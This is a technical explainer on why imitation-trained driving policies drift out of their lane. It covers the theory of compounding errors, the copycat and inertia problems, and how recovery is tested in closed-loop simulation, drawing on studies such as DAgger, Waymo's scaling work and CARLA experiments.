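# How Imitation-Trained Driving Policies Recover After Drifting Off the Human Path, and How Recovery Is Tested

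## Why an imitation-trained car drifts off the demonstrated path

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a car senses into steering and speed, or into a short planned path that a simpler controller follows. Imitation learning produces such a policy from recordings of a competent driver, usually a human and sometimes a program, so nobody has to write down the rules of good driving. The approach dates back at least to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, and many current systems still start with imitation learning. Its best-known weakness, which has been known for nearly as long, is that a policy can match the recorded driver closely at every recorded moment and still drift slowly out of its lane and fail to return once it controls the car.

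### From recordings to a policy

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats driving as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the steps. An expert drives, and a logger stores at each instant the observation o (a camera frame, the speed, perhaps the route) together with the action a that the expert took. Training then breaks the drives up into one large pile of M separate pairs. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ proposes an action for each observation, and a loss ℓ measures how far the proposal lies from what the expert did. Gradient descent changes θ a little at a time, one small random batch after another, to bring down the average loss:

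θ* = arg min over θ of (1/M) Σ ℓ(a_j, π_θ(o_j))

Here π_θ is the policy and θ* the parameters that training settles on.

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, most or all of it by the simulator's autopilot. The network takes in the last five frames of camera and laser-scanner data, along with the car's motion and the course of the lane ahead, and outputs throttle, brake and steering twenty times a second. On data held out from training, its steering differed from the autopilot's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

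That sounds like a good driver. But nothing in the formula refers to what happens next. On the road each action moves the car, and the moved car produces the next observation. At twenty decisions a second, one minute of driving takes 1,200 of them, and every one after the first rests on a situation that the policy's own earlier decisions helped to create. The loss averages over the expert's situations, while the driving takes place in the policy's. Covariate shift is the name for this difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets when it drives. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes how it feeds itself: small errors lead to unfamiliar situations, where the errors tend to be larger. (How quickly they can grow is a question for theory, where the standard worst-case bound rises with the square of the length of the drive.)

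The same difference separates open-loop from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the policy's output is scored but does not change what the policy receives next. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and so determine its next observations. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. Researchers keep using them because they need few resources and are repeatable. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one closed-loop benchmark, treats closed-loop testing as the more faithful measure, though safety largely confines it to simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulated physics and chance events in the scenario, so the policy may not be the cause of a failure.

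### The expert corridor

Human drivers use only a narrow range of the positions, headings and speeds open to them. This report uses "expert corridor" as a working name, not an established term, for the range that the demonstrations cover. Research on sedatives gives some idea of its width. *Validating lane drifts as a predictive measure of drug or sleepiness induced driving impairment* (Vinckenbosch, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2020) pooled 315 baseline drives of 100 km each on Dutch main roads, by people who had taken a placebo or nothing at all. The car's sideways position had a standard deviation of about 19 cm. Excursions of more than a metre from a driver's average position, lasting eight seconds, occurred three times according to the abstract and five times according to the detailed results. The higher count works out to one in about 6,000 km. The drivers had been told to hold a steady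 position in mid-lane and had a driving instructor beside them, so everyday driving is probably looser. But it would have to be much looser for a recording to contain many examples of a car a metre out of place.

Drift here means that the car gradually leaves the expert corridor through the policy's own errors, not that a driver deliberately makes the tyres slip sideways. Recovery means that the car returns safely to its lane and route after leaving the corridor, and stays there, so a car that swings back across its lane and out over the other side has not recovered.

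Current models still show the effect. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined turns at junctions in simulators that rebuild real streets from driving logs. When one released model was placed at poses from the human driver's own path, its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around that path on 2–3% of frames inside a junction. The figure rose to 12% when the model drove on from its own states. This increase is a measure of covariate shift, though only for one model on one set of turns. On straight road, a car that drifted generally steered back, and most of the models got through. The models had more trouble at junctions, where rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry made them fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

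*LEAD* (2025), which trained a cloned policy in CARLA, attributes much of the remaining gap between the policy and its expert program to compounding errors and an inability to recover after leaving the route. This is the research team's judgement about the limits of its own system.

### Half a degree of heading error

If a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road and its policy holds a heading that is wrong by 0.5 degrees (0.0087 radians), it drifts sideways at 20 × 0.0087, or about 0.17 m/s. That drift would not look alarming in any single frame. After ten seconds, though, the car has moved 1.7 m sideways, roughly nine times the standard deviation given above for human drivers. If it started in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, its centre is now almost on the lane line.

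Now let the policy respond to its offset as well. For every metre the car is off centre, the policy adds 0.5 m/s of sideways speed back towards the centre, a correction rate k of 0.5 per second. With y for the offset, v for the speed and ψ for the heading error in radians:

dy/dt = vψ − ky

The offset stops growing where the two terms cancel, at y = vψ/k, or about 0.35 m. The car drifts most of that distance in the first few seconds and then stays near that offset. The heading error is the same as before, but it now produces a fixed offset instead of one that grows by a sixth of a metre every second.

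Suppose, though, that the policy learned this correction only near the lane centre, where its data lay. The correction works in full out to 0.5 m, and its speed then falls steadily to zero at 1 m. Undisturbed, the car still settles at 0.35 m and appears to drive normally. But the outward and inward speeds now also balance at about 0.65 m, and this second balance is unstable. If a gust leaves the car at 0.6 m, it returns to 0.35 m, but from 0.7 m it drifts outward, slowly at first and then faster as the correction weakens. Beyond 1 m there is no correction, so even if the heading error vanished, the car would stay at whatever offset it had reached. Because the correction peaks at 0.25 m/s, a constant heading error of 0.75 degrees, which moves the car outward at 0.26 m/s, would carry it out of the lane from any starting point.

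The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the policy sets sideways speed directly, whereas a real car changes heading through the steering and responds late. A strong correction that arrives late can make a car weave, so an engineer cannot fix the drift just by increasing k.

If human offsets follow a bell curve centred on the lane centre with a standard deviation of 19 cm, about 99% of recorded frames lie within half a metre of the centre. On those frames, the policy with the fading correction gives exactly the same output as the policy whose correction never fades. The policy with no correction differs from them by only about 0.3 degrees of heading at a typical offset of 20 cm. The three policies therefore have almost the same average error on the recording, although one of them leaves its lane within ten seconds. Recovery depends on how a policy's output changes as the car moves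 away from the path, including in places where the recording has no frames, while average prediction error only measures how wrong the output is on the recorded frames.

*Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023), a post by the founder of comma.ai, describes this drift on the highway in the first model for openpilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The model predicted the human's steering angle from the camera image, and it drove for perhaps ten seconds before drifting to one side of the lane. The post's explanation is similar to the equation. Each step's error alters the next image, so the car's drift depends on the running sum of the errors. If the errors share a sign, as with the constant heading error, the sum grows steadily. If they are independent, the sum still wanders without limit. The car stays in its lane only if new errors tend to cancel earlier ones, and low loss on held-out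 recordings does not guarantee that they will. The company's first fix was a second model that estimated the car's position between the lane lines. The software subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the steering command, which is the −ky term added by hand.

### The first deviation, and the missing way back

Several things can first push the car off the path. The policy's predictions are never exact, because the network has limited capacity and its demonstrations are finite. Steering acts with a delay, and at 20 m/s the car travels four metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. Wind, ruts and a sloping surface move the car whatever the policy does. The policy can also misread the scene, for instance by mistaking a seam in the tarmac for a lane line. Santana adds that the demonstrations themselves contain overshot turns and hesitations, which a policy that imitates them accurately will reproduce.

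How long each cause lasts matters more than its size. A gust is a single push, and any working correction removes its effect in a few seconds. A misread lane line acts like the constant heading error for as long as it is misread. An error can also last longer when a policy has learned to continue its own recent motion, which is known as the copycat problem.

In each case, the policy needs examples of returning to the path, and ordinary driving supplies few because people correct their errors while they are still small. Someone collecting data on a public road cannot responsibly steer toward the verge to record the return. If they did, the recording would also contain the swerve out, and the cloned policy would learn to copy it unless someone cut that part.

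A policy may learn little about recovery even from the small offsets in a recording. A driver who is 10 cm left of centre will usually carry straight on, because 10 cm makes no practical difference. A policy that predicts the most likely human action will do the same, and its next error then adds to the last. In the example's terms, the recording may contain hardly any k to learn.

The selection of training data can further narrow the range of driving the car learns from. NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, a 2016 account of a camera-to-steering system, says that for lane following the team kept only footage of the driver staying in a lane. It also warns that a car trained on human driving alone "will slowly drift off the road". In Kieto's data, 89% of the training examples show straight driving, even though the collection procedure balanced the manoeuvres, because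 a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. A filter that removed ambiguous examples also removed some of the moments when a turn begins.

Yet that policy drove alone in CARLA for hours without a collision, on both training routes and new ones, although its training data included no examples made specially to teach recovery. Kieto also saw it return from large deviations, but did not claim that it does so systematically without a controlled test. Two features of the set-up probably help. The policy receives 25 points along the lane centre, which the simulator computes from the car's true position, so it can read its offset directly, whereas most policies must infer it from an image. Its training recordings also start with the car up to 25 cm and 3 degrees out of line, so the data include some small corrections. Drift is therefore not inevitable with cloning,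 but recovery depends on the corrections that the demonstrations and inputs happen to provide.

### Five views on the remedy

Researchers disagree about where the missing correction should come from. Some think enough good demonstrations will supply it. They can cite a Waymo result, summarised in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), that within one family of models, open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates follow a power law as data and computing grow. *ChauffeurNet*, by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, found 30 million examples insufficient for plain cloning and argued that developers should create the missing cases by perturbing recorded drives. Others, including comma.ai in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, hold that the policy must drive for itself and then receive corrections in the situations it actually reaches. Advocates of reinforcement learning want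 the policy to learn recovery from rewards for progress and penalties for crashes instead of an expert's answers; *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) counts the systems CaRL and GIGAFlow in this group. The last approach is to have a separate controller handle recovery instead of the cloned policy, and openpilot's hand-added lane term was a small early example.

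## How fast small errors grow, in theory

The half-degree example followed one car along one straight road. Theorists ask more generally how much worse than the expert a policy can drive if it agrees closely with the expert on the recording. Their proven answers range from a gap that doesn't depend on the length of the drive to an error that doubles every few steps. The answers differ because they depend on what counts as an error and how the vehicle reacts to one.

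### One mistake, never undone

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's extra penalty, compared with the expert's, can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (the worst possible). In situations that the expert reaches, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability e. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, and it never recovers, so it receives a penalty of 1 at every step from then on.

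Until that first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still among the expert's situations and e still applies. The first mistake therefore falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it leaves T − t + 1 steps to pay for. Adding up over all the steps gives:

extra cost = Te + (T − 1)e(1 − e) + (T − 2)e(1 − e)² + … + e(1 − e)^(T−1)

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) presents the sum in this form and attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's "inability to get back on track". When eT is small, the factors (1 − e) have little effect on the total, which is roughly e times the sum of the whole numbers up to T, or about eT²/2. The total cannot exceed T, since no step adds more than 1.

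For one minute at 20 decisions a second, T is 1,200. Let e be 0.00001, or one wrong decision in 100,000. The chance of any mistake during the minute is about 1.2%, but a mistake spoils an average of 600 steps, half the minute. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore 0.012 × 600 = 7.2. If the car corrected every error immediately, each error would spoil only one step, and the expected total would be 0.012.

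| Length of drive | Errors undone at once | Errors undone after two seconds | Errors never undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.012 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| 10 minutes | 0.12 | 4.8 | 690 |
| 1 hour | 0.72 | 29 | 20,700 |

The figures in the first two columns grow in proportion to the length of the drive. In the last column, a drive ten times as long has a figure nearly a hundred times as large. The growth slows by the one-hour mark only because each drive can go wrong just once, and the policy has by then gone wrong in about half of them.

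The theorem's bound is T²e, twice the figure derived above, because e is an average over the drive and the mistakes need not be spread evenly. If they all fall on the first step, that step goes wrong with probability eT, and all T steps then count as errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it. But the bound describes the worst possible task, which driving in a motorway lane may or may not resemble.

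### What one wrong action can cost

The same paper contains a second bound, uTe, for a policy that keeps its error rate down to e in the situations it reaches itself. The constant u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. More exactly, let Q(s, a) be the total remaining cost when the car takes action a in situation s and the expert drives from there to the end. Then u is the smallest number for which

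Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action) ≤ u

holds for every action, at every time, in every situation that the policy reaches.

The proof compares a series of drives over the same road. In the first, the expert makes every decision. In the second, the policy makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest. In the third, the policy makes the first two, and so on until it makes them all. Any two consecutive drives differ in who makes one decision, and the policy makes that decision in a situation it brought about. On average, its decision differs from the expert's with probability e, and when it does, it adds at most u. Summing over T decisions gives a bound of uTe.

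So u measures how recoverable the task is. Ross and colleagues note that if the expert can get back within a few steps to roughly where it would have been anyway, u stays at a modest constant however long the drive is. In the half-degree example, a correction rate of 0.5 per second shrinks an offset by about 2.5% at each step. If cost is proportional to offset, the total cost for an expert who corrects at that rate is about 40 times the cost of the first step, whether the drive lasts a minute or a day. No driver can repair a collision, so in that case u can be as large as T, and uTe becomes T²e again.

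Because u is the largest value over all the situations the policy reaches, a single stretch beside an unfenced drop can set it, even if recovery is easy on the rest of the route. It also describes the road, the car and the expert, but not the learned policy's own ability to recover. A clone that never returns to its lane accumulates a total error of eT²/2 even on a road where an expert would have been back in two seconds.

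The better bound therefore needs a low error rate off the expert's path, which cloning does not provide. Ross and colleagues obtain it with DAgger, a procedure in which the expert supplies the right action for situations that the learning policy reached. A network of limited size may fit the expert less well over this wider set of situations than over those on the expert's path, so comparing 0.012 with 7.2, which assumes the same error rate e for both, may make DAgger look somewhat better than it is.

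*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that, in the worst case, DAgger and other methods that query the expert during training cannot improve on behaviour cloning. This is consistent with the two bounds, because the worst case includes tasks in which nobody can repair a mistake. In those tasks u is close to T, so the bounds nearly coincide and querying the expert helps little.

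### How far the demonstrations reach

Many cloned policies do far better than T²e would suggest. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, most of them then at the self-driving company Aurora Innovation, explain this by sorting tasks into regimes.

In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, so enough data will push e towards zero and leave no error to compound. In the hard regime, some error always remains, and the policy can also reach situations that the expert never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable unless the expert answers further questions. In the regime between them, which the paper calls the Goldilocks regime, some error also remains, but the policy visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert did. Plain cloning then falls short of the expert by at most the smaller of TCue and T²e.

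For the one-minute drive with u = 40, the first expression comes to 0.48 × C and the second to 14.4, so coverage improves the guarantee as long as C stays below 30. C can easily exceed that limit because people keep so close to the lane centre. If their offsets follow the bell curve with a standard deviation of 19 cm, people are half a metre off centre about 32 times less often than they are at the centre, and a metre off about a million times less often. A policy that spent even a hundredth as much time a metre out as people spend in mid-lane would have a C of around 10,000. The true figure is probably lower, since the Dutch drives contained more metre-wide excursions than a bell curve predicts, but ordinary recordings still seem to put small wobbles in the Goldilocks regime and real departures from the lane in the hard one.

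Spencer and colleagues guess that the middle regime is common in practice. To exploit it, they use a simulator to find where the policy tends to go, then give more weight in training to the recorded examples from those places. If the weights are accurate, the extra cost falls to the order of Te without any new questions to the expert. Reweighting cannot help in places where the recording has no examples.

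The paper's experiments don't show how common the regime is. On seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, plain cloning came close to the expert on most. It scored 500 points to the expert's 500 at balancing a pole, and 3,258 to 3,554 with a simulated hopping robot. The paper concludes that these benchmarks are too easy to show compounding errors. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that a cloned driving policy will handle such errors.

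The bounds average the error e over the expert's own driving. Developers usually curate their data, as NVIDIA's team did when it kept only lane-following footage, so a low error on their data set does not mean that e is low. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies data of this kind, in which the actions are the expert's but the situations appear in different proportions than in the expert's driving.

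### Counting whole drives instead of steps

The square in T²e has two sources. One factor of T comes from adding up the chance of a mistake over the drive, and the other from letting a mistake carry a penalty as large as T. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), gave conditions under which both disappear. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), summarise the result as showing that a longer horizon may do no harm if training minimises the log loss. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action, and its sum over a drive scores the drive as a whole.

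The reasoning is simple for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Let d be the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the drive, and let R be the cost of the worst possible drive. A drive with no departure costs the same as the expert's, so the extra cost is at most dR. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, R is 1 however long the drive lasts. Nor does d have to grow with the number of steps, T. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so if the policy uses the same network at every step, the error per step can fall about as fast as T rises.

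This guarantee is encouraging for cloning, but it doesn't show that a policy can recover. It would hold even for a car that never returned to the path after leaving it, as long as the car rarely left. It also compares drives with demonstrations of the same length. If a policy learns from one-minute recordings and then drives for an hour, its error per step remains the same as it was after training, so the chance of leaving the path grows with the length of the drive. With e = 0.00001, that chance rises from 1.2% in a minute to about 51% in an hour.

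### When every action is slightly wrong

The analysis so far treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a chess move or a word. But steering is continuous, and a network almost never reproduces the driver's exact angle. Kieto's policy, with its average steering error of 0.013, would count as mistaken at nearly every step, so e would be close to 1 and the bounds would rule out nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that more data need not lower e. For smooth functions of one variable learned from n exact samples, the typical error can shrink in proportion to 1/n while the probability of an inexact answer stays at 1.

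They therefore measure the size of the error and examine how the system responds to it. They count a system as benign only if it meets a strict condition called exponential incremental stability. If two copies of such a system start from slightly different positions and receive the same inputs, the gap between them after t steps is at most C × ρ^t times the initial gap, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. The effect of a difference in the inputs at any one step fades in the same way.

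The paper's main theorem shows that small errors can grow exponentially even in such a system. It constructs a family of tasks that are stable in this sense both when left alone and when the expert is in control, and in which demonstrations suffice to make the training error small. Yet for any method that learns from the demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, the family contains a task on which the error in operation is at least of the order of 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Adding the same random noise in every situation does not help. At 20 decisions a second, growth of 5% per step means doubling every 0.7 seconds, though the 1.05 comes from the construction, not from measurements on a car.

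The proof uses two systems that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations. Each can move in two directions. The demonstrations show how the expert reacts to a displacement in the second direction but not in the first, and a small prediction error pushes the learner in the first. Left alone, the first system is stable only because its two directions are coupled, and the expert's demonstrated action cancels that coupling. A learner that copies the action must therefore add its own correction, of strength a, in the first direction. With the construction's one free parameter set to 0.2, the first system is stable only if a is below −0.2, and the second only if a is above −0.05. No value of a meets both conditions, so the error grows on at least one of the systems.

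In the half-degree example, the recording left the strength of the correction open. Here, a strength that rescues one system destabilises the other.

Simulations on this construction behaved as the theorem predicts. As training went on, the ordinary cloned network's error on held-out data fell while its error in operation rose. Random inputs ended up doing better than every learned policy, because the system's own stability damped them. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than the ordinary clone, and better still when it carried out actions in chunks of four or eight before observing the system again. Simchowitz and colleagues say chunking helps because a policy does not react to its own errors during a chunk, which gives the stable system time to damp them.

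The paper also identifies several ways out:

- If the learned policy and the system together are stable, the error in operation is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the training error added up over the drive, where L limits how sharply the policy's output can change. With the correction rate of 0.5 per second, 1/(1 − ρ) is again about 40.
- If the expert corrects displacements and the demonstrations spread smoothly enough over the surrounding states, plain cloning is enough once its training error is small. The remaining growth is proportional to the length of the drive. Random noise during data collection can produce such a spread.
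- A policy with memory can observe how the system responded to its last action and choose the next correction accordingly. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, this brings the error to zero within a few steps.

Well-spread demonstrations help even if the system is unstable when left alone, as long as the expert keeps it stable. Without that spread, the theoretical result is worse than the previous one. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable, high-dimensional systems on which the error grows on the order of 2^T, again up to a ceiling, for any method that learns only from demonstrations, even if it uses memory.

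Follow-up work studies practical remedies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues for action chunking and for demonstrations that include deliberate exploration. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies policies that sort continuous actions into bins. With bins, actions can again be counted as right or wrong, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially.

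### Where a car fits

The quadratic and exponential results are compatible because they concern different quantities, even though T² is far smaller than 1.05^T on any long drive. In the quadratic bound, the policy usually matches the expert exactly, and a mistake may do its full damage at once, so the damage has no room to grow. The exponential result starts from a very small error that is always present. An offset of one millimetre that grows by 5% per step reaches a metre in about seven seconds. The cost per step is then at its maximum, and the total for the drive still never exceeds T. The horizon-free result requires the policy to match the expert exactly throughout most drives, which does not happen when steering varies smoothly.

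The continuous-action results better fit a policy that outputs a steering angle or path coordinates and is trained to minimize the distance to what the human did. A policy that picks from a fixed set of paths and trains with log loss is closer to Foster, Block and Misra's setting. The fit is still only approximate, because most of these results assume a deterministic expert, while two good drivers will differ by 10 cm on the same bend, and so will one driver on two different days.

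A car left alone is neither stable nor exponentially unstable. A heading error makes the offset grow steadily, as in the half-degree example. If the steering is slightly off, so that the path bends by 0.0001 radians per metre, a car at 20 m/s moves 0.02t² metres sideways in t seconds, or 2 m in ten seconds. That is a serious drift, but it is much slower than exponential growth. The argument for chunking also doesn't carry over directly, because the road doesn't pull a car back to mid-lane between the policy's observations. A low-level controller can hold the car to the planned path, but it will also follow a path that leads out of the lane.

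In another respect, driving is easier than the theorem's constructions. The exponential lower bound for stable systems depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know fairly well how a car responds to steering, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner with this knowledge could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Ordinary behaviour cloning does not impose this restriction. A camera-based policy would also have to judge its offset correctly from the image, whereas the theorems assume that the learner observes the full state.

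Error growth in a particular car therefore depends on whether the learned policy and the vehicle are stable together, and over what range of offsets. The policy with the fading correction was stable only out to about 0.65 m, whereas the guarantee for stable loops assumes that gaps shrink from any starting point. Kieto's policy drove for hours despite constant small errors, so something in that loop must have cancelled them, at least near the lane centre. The junction tests by Gao and colleagues, which used 4-degree rotations, suggest a much narrower stable range during turns.

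## The view that enough good demonstrations will do

The simplest of the five views is that a cloned policy needs no special recovery training. Supporters argue that a policy trained on enough careful human driving will rarely leave the expert corridor, and that the recordings will contain enough small corrections for it to learn how to return when it does. The best evidence for this view is a scaling study by Waymo, the robotaxi company. The main objection is that a policy can fit its recordings closely by relying on cues that become useless once it controls the car, and more recordings of the same kind may not fix this.

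### Why more data might be enough

A policy that fits the expert better leaves the corridor less often. In the earlier example, one wrong decision in 100,000 gave a 51% chance of leaving the expert's path within an hour. If more data brought the rate down to one in a million, the chance would be about 7%. The horizon-free guarantee of Foster, Block and Misra rests on the same idea. But gusts and ruts push the car around however well the policy predicts, so the argument holds only if the recordings also contain corrections.

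Waymo's study used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. If the drivers kept to mid-lane about as closely as the Dutch volunteers did, with a standard deviation of 19 cm, they would have spent roughly 3,800 hours more than half a metre off centre, far more than anyone would record on purpose. Larger departures would be much rarer. At the Dutch rate of one eight-second excursion of a metre in about 6,000 km, the data set would contain some 1,500 such excursions, totalling a little over three hours of driving.

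Those figures are order-of-magnitude guesses. The average speed in Waymo's data works out at about 12.5 miles an hour, which suggests mostly city streets, where a driver half a metre off centre may be passing a parked van rather than drifting. Such frames teach a policy to leave the lane centre as well as return to it. Waymo's report does not count the corrections in its data, though it notes that "less interesting modes, like driving straight" dominate.

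A fleet's sensors also record other road users. Waymo trained some models without any examples of its own car's driving and found that ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. Ordinary motorists probably drift more than professional safety drivers, so this larger set of data may contain more corrections per mile. However, Waymo made all of these observations from its own cars, so their value elsewhere is uncertain.

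### What Waymo measured

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Safety drivers drove all the demonstration miles themselves. The models receive a processed description of the scene, not camera images. It consists of the road layout, the traffic lights, and five seconds of past positions, headings and speeds for the road users. From this, a model predicts the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users, choosing each small movement from a fixed vocabulary. Training minimises the log loss, so the set-up is close to the one in which theory is most favourable to cloning.

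The team trained models at seven compute budgets spanning more than two orders of magnitude. For each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and number of training examples. The best model size grew as the 0.63 power of compute and the best number of examples as the 0.44 power, so with ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The loss of the best models fell roughly as a power law of compute.

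To test driving, the team briefly retrained the models to plan for one car along a given route. Each drive lasted 30 seconds in a simulator that mixed recorded traffic with simulated road users that could react. Ten times a second, the policy sampled 128 possible futures, picked the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress, and carried out the first tenth of a second of that plan. The team tuned the adjustment so that all the models drove about equally assertively.

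A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell along with the loss as training compute increased. The curve fitted a power law plus a constant, where the constant represents failures that more compute would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their compute budgets do not cover a wide enough range to establish a power law for driving performance. They suspect that the constant reflects the limited data, overlapping training examples and the basic description of the scene.

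The result is good evidence that better imitation can produce better driving, because little changed in the comparison except scale. It is only indirect evidence about recovery. Leaving the lane did not count as a failure, so a car could wander over a line and still pass as long as it hit nothing and covered about the right distance. The policy also went beyond plain cloning by choosing the most central of 128 samples, which discards many unusual errors before they reach the steering.

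*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how often cloned policies leave the road or collide when trained on growing numbers of recorded scenes. The policies were trained with three random seeds and tested in a simulator on scenes left out of training. Both kinds of failure became rarer with more data, but the improvement approached a plateau at about 20,000 scenes.

Waymo's finding also applies to a single family of models. Waymo's team did not test whether the relation holds across different architectures, though *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* describes it as failing there. Waymo's report only contrasts the result with earlier studies that compared unlike models and found no such link.

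### The copycat problem

A policy can lower its average prediction error by using any cue that predicts the expert's next action, even one the expert wasn't responding to. The expert's previous action is often an excellent cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, but if it were driving the car, it would never start moving.

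Wen and colleagues named this the copycat problem and proposed that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. Driving usually meets the first condition. A policy meets the second if its inputs include the car's recent speed or turning, or even two successive camera frames.

A small model shows how copying turns into drift. Let a policy choose its yaw rate, meaning how fast the car turns, ten times a second:

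next yaw rate = c × last yaw rate + (1 − c) × yaw rate the road calls for + ε

Suppose c = 0.95 and ε is a constant error of 0.1 degrees per second. On a recording, the policy's yaw rate is wrong by only 0.1 each time, because the previous yaw rate is the human's and is nearly right for the road. When the policy is driving, the previous yaw rate is its own, so 95% of each error carries over into the next decision and the error climbs towards ε/(1 − c), or 2 degrees per second. On a straight road at 10 m/s, before any correction, the car points 3 degrees off after three seconds and is 0.6 m out of place. A second later it is 1.3 m out. Without the copying, the same ε would have moved the car about 8 cm in the first three seconds. Any correction has to come through the middle term, which has a weight of one-twentieth, so it takes about two seconds to have most of its effect.

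More data need not make c smaller. People turn for reasons, some of which the camera may miss, so a human's recent turning is good evidence about the road, and a policy that fits the recordings perfectly should use it. But when the policy turns by mistake, that turn is not evidence about the road. The policy cannot learn this difference from the recordings, because a human made every turn in them.

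Researchers had seen the symptom before it had this name. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that sees the car's dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the lamp is on and predicts the recorded driver well, though the lamp is an effect of braking. The paper also reproduces an earlier comparison of two policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than the one that did not. But when the two drove, the policy with past positions covered little more than half the distance and needed about twice as many interventions, even though its training had included perturbations of the expert's driving.

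De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs in simple control tasks and video games. On some tasks the policy then needed many more demonstrations to overcome the shortcut and do as well as it had without that input, and on others it failed completely.

In Codevilla, Santana and colleagues' *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), extra data made the problem worse. The team trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program in CARLA. Most of the best results came from the 10-hour policies, particularly in dense traffic and in new conditions. As the data grew, more drives failed because the car stood still without trying to use the throttle. The paper calls this the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next instant, so the policy learns to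 associate low speed with not accelerating.

This is evidence against repetitive data more than against large data sets. All 100 hours came from one small simulated town, and Codevilla and colleagues attributed the decline partly to that lack of variety. Results also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random seed. As a partial remedy, the team trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to learn visual cues for how fast it should be going. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

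Wen and colleagues trained policies not to rely on copying the previous action. They added a second network, which receives the next action and the policy's internal features and learns to predict the previous action. They trained the policy to make that prediction difficult, so its features lose information about the previous action unless that information also helps predict the next one. This improved performance on six simulated robot tasks using only recorded demonstrations, so a developer may be able to reduce copying without collecting any new kind of data.

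### Off the road in four seconds

Most of these examples concern stopping and starting. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes the problem in steering. The report comes from the Robotaxi Working Group of the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software. Its model receives camera images, a detailed map with the route drawn on it, and the car's speed, acceleration, yaw rate and path curvature over the previous 6.4 seconds. It outputs the acceleration and curvature for the next 6.4 seconds. This setup fully meets Wen's second condition, because the inputs include past values of both quantities the model has to predict.

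The working group released two versions and ran the closed-loop test on the earlier one. On recorded driving, that version's planned positions over three seconds differed from the human's by an average of 0.85 m, compared with 1.16 m when assuming constant velocity. The group then let it drive in NVIDIA's driving simulator, AlpaSim, in five street scenes rebuilt from real recordings. It hit nothing, but in four of the five scenes it left the road between 2.5 and 4.1 seconds after taking control.

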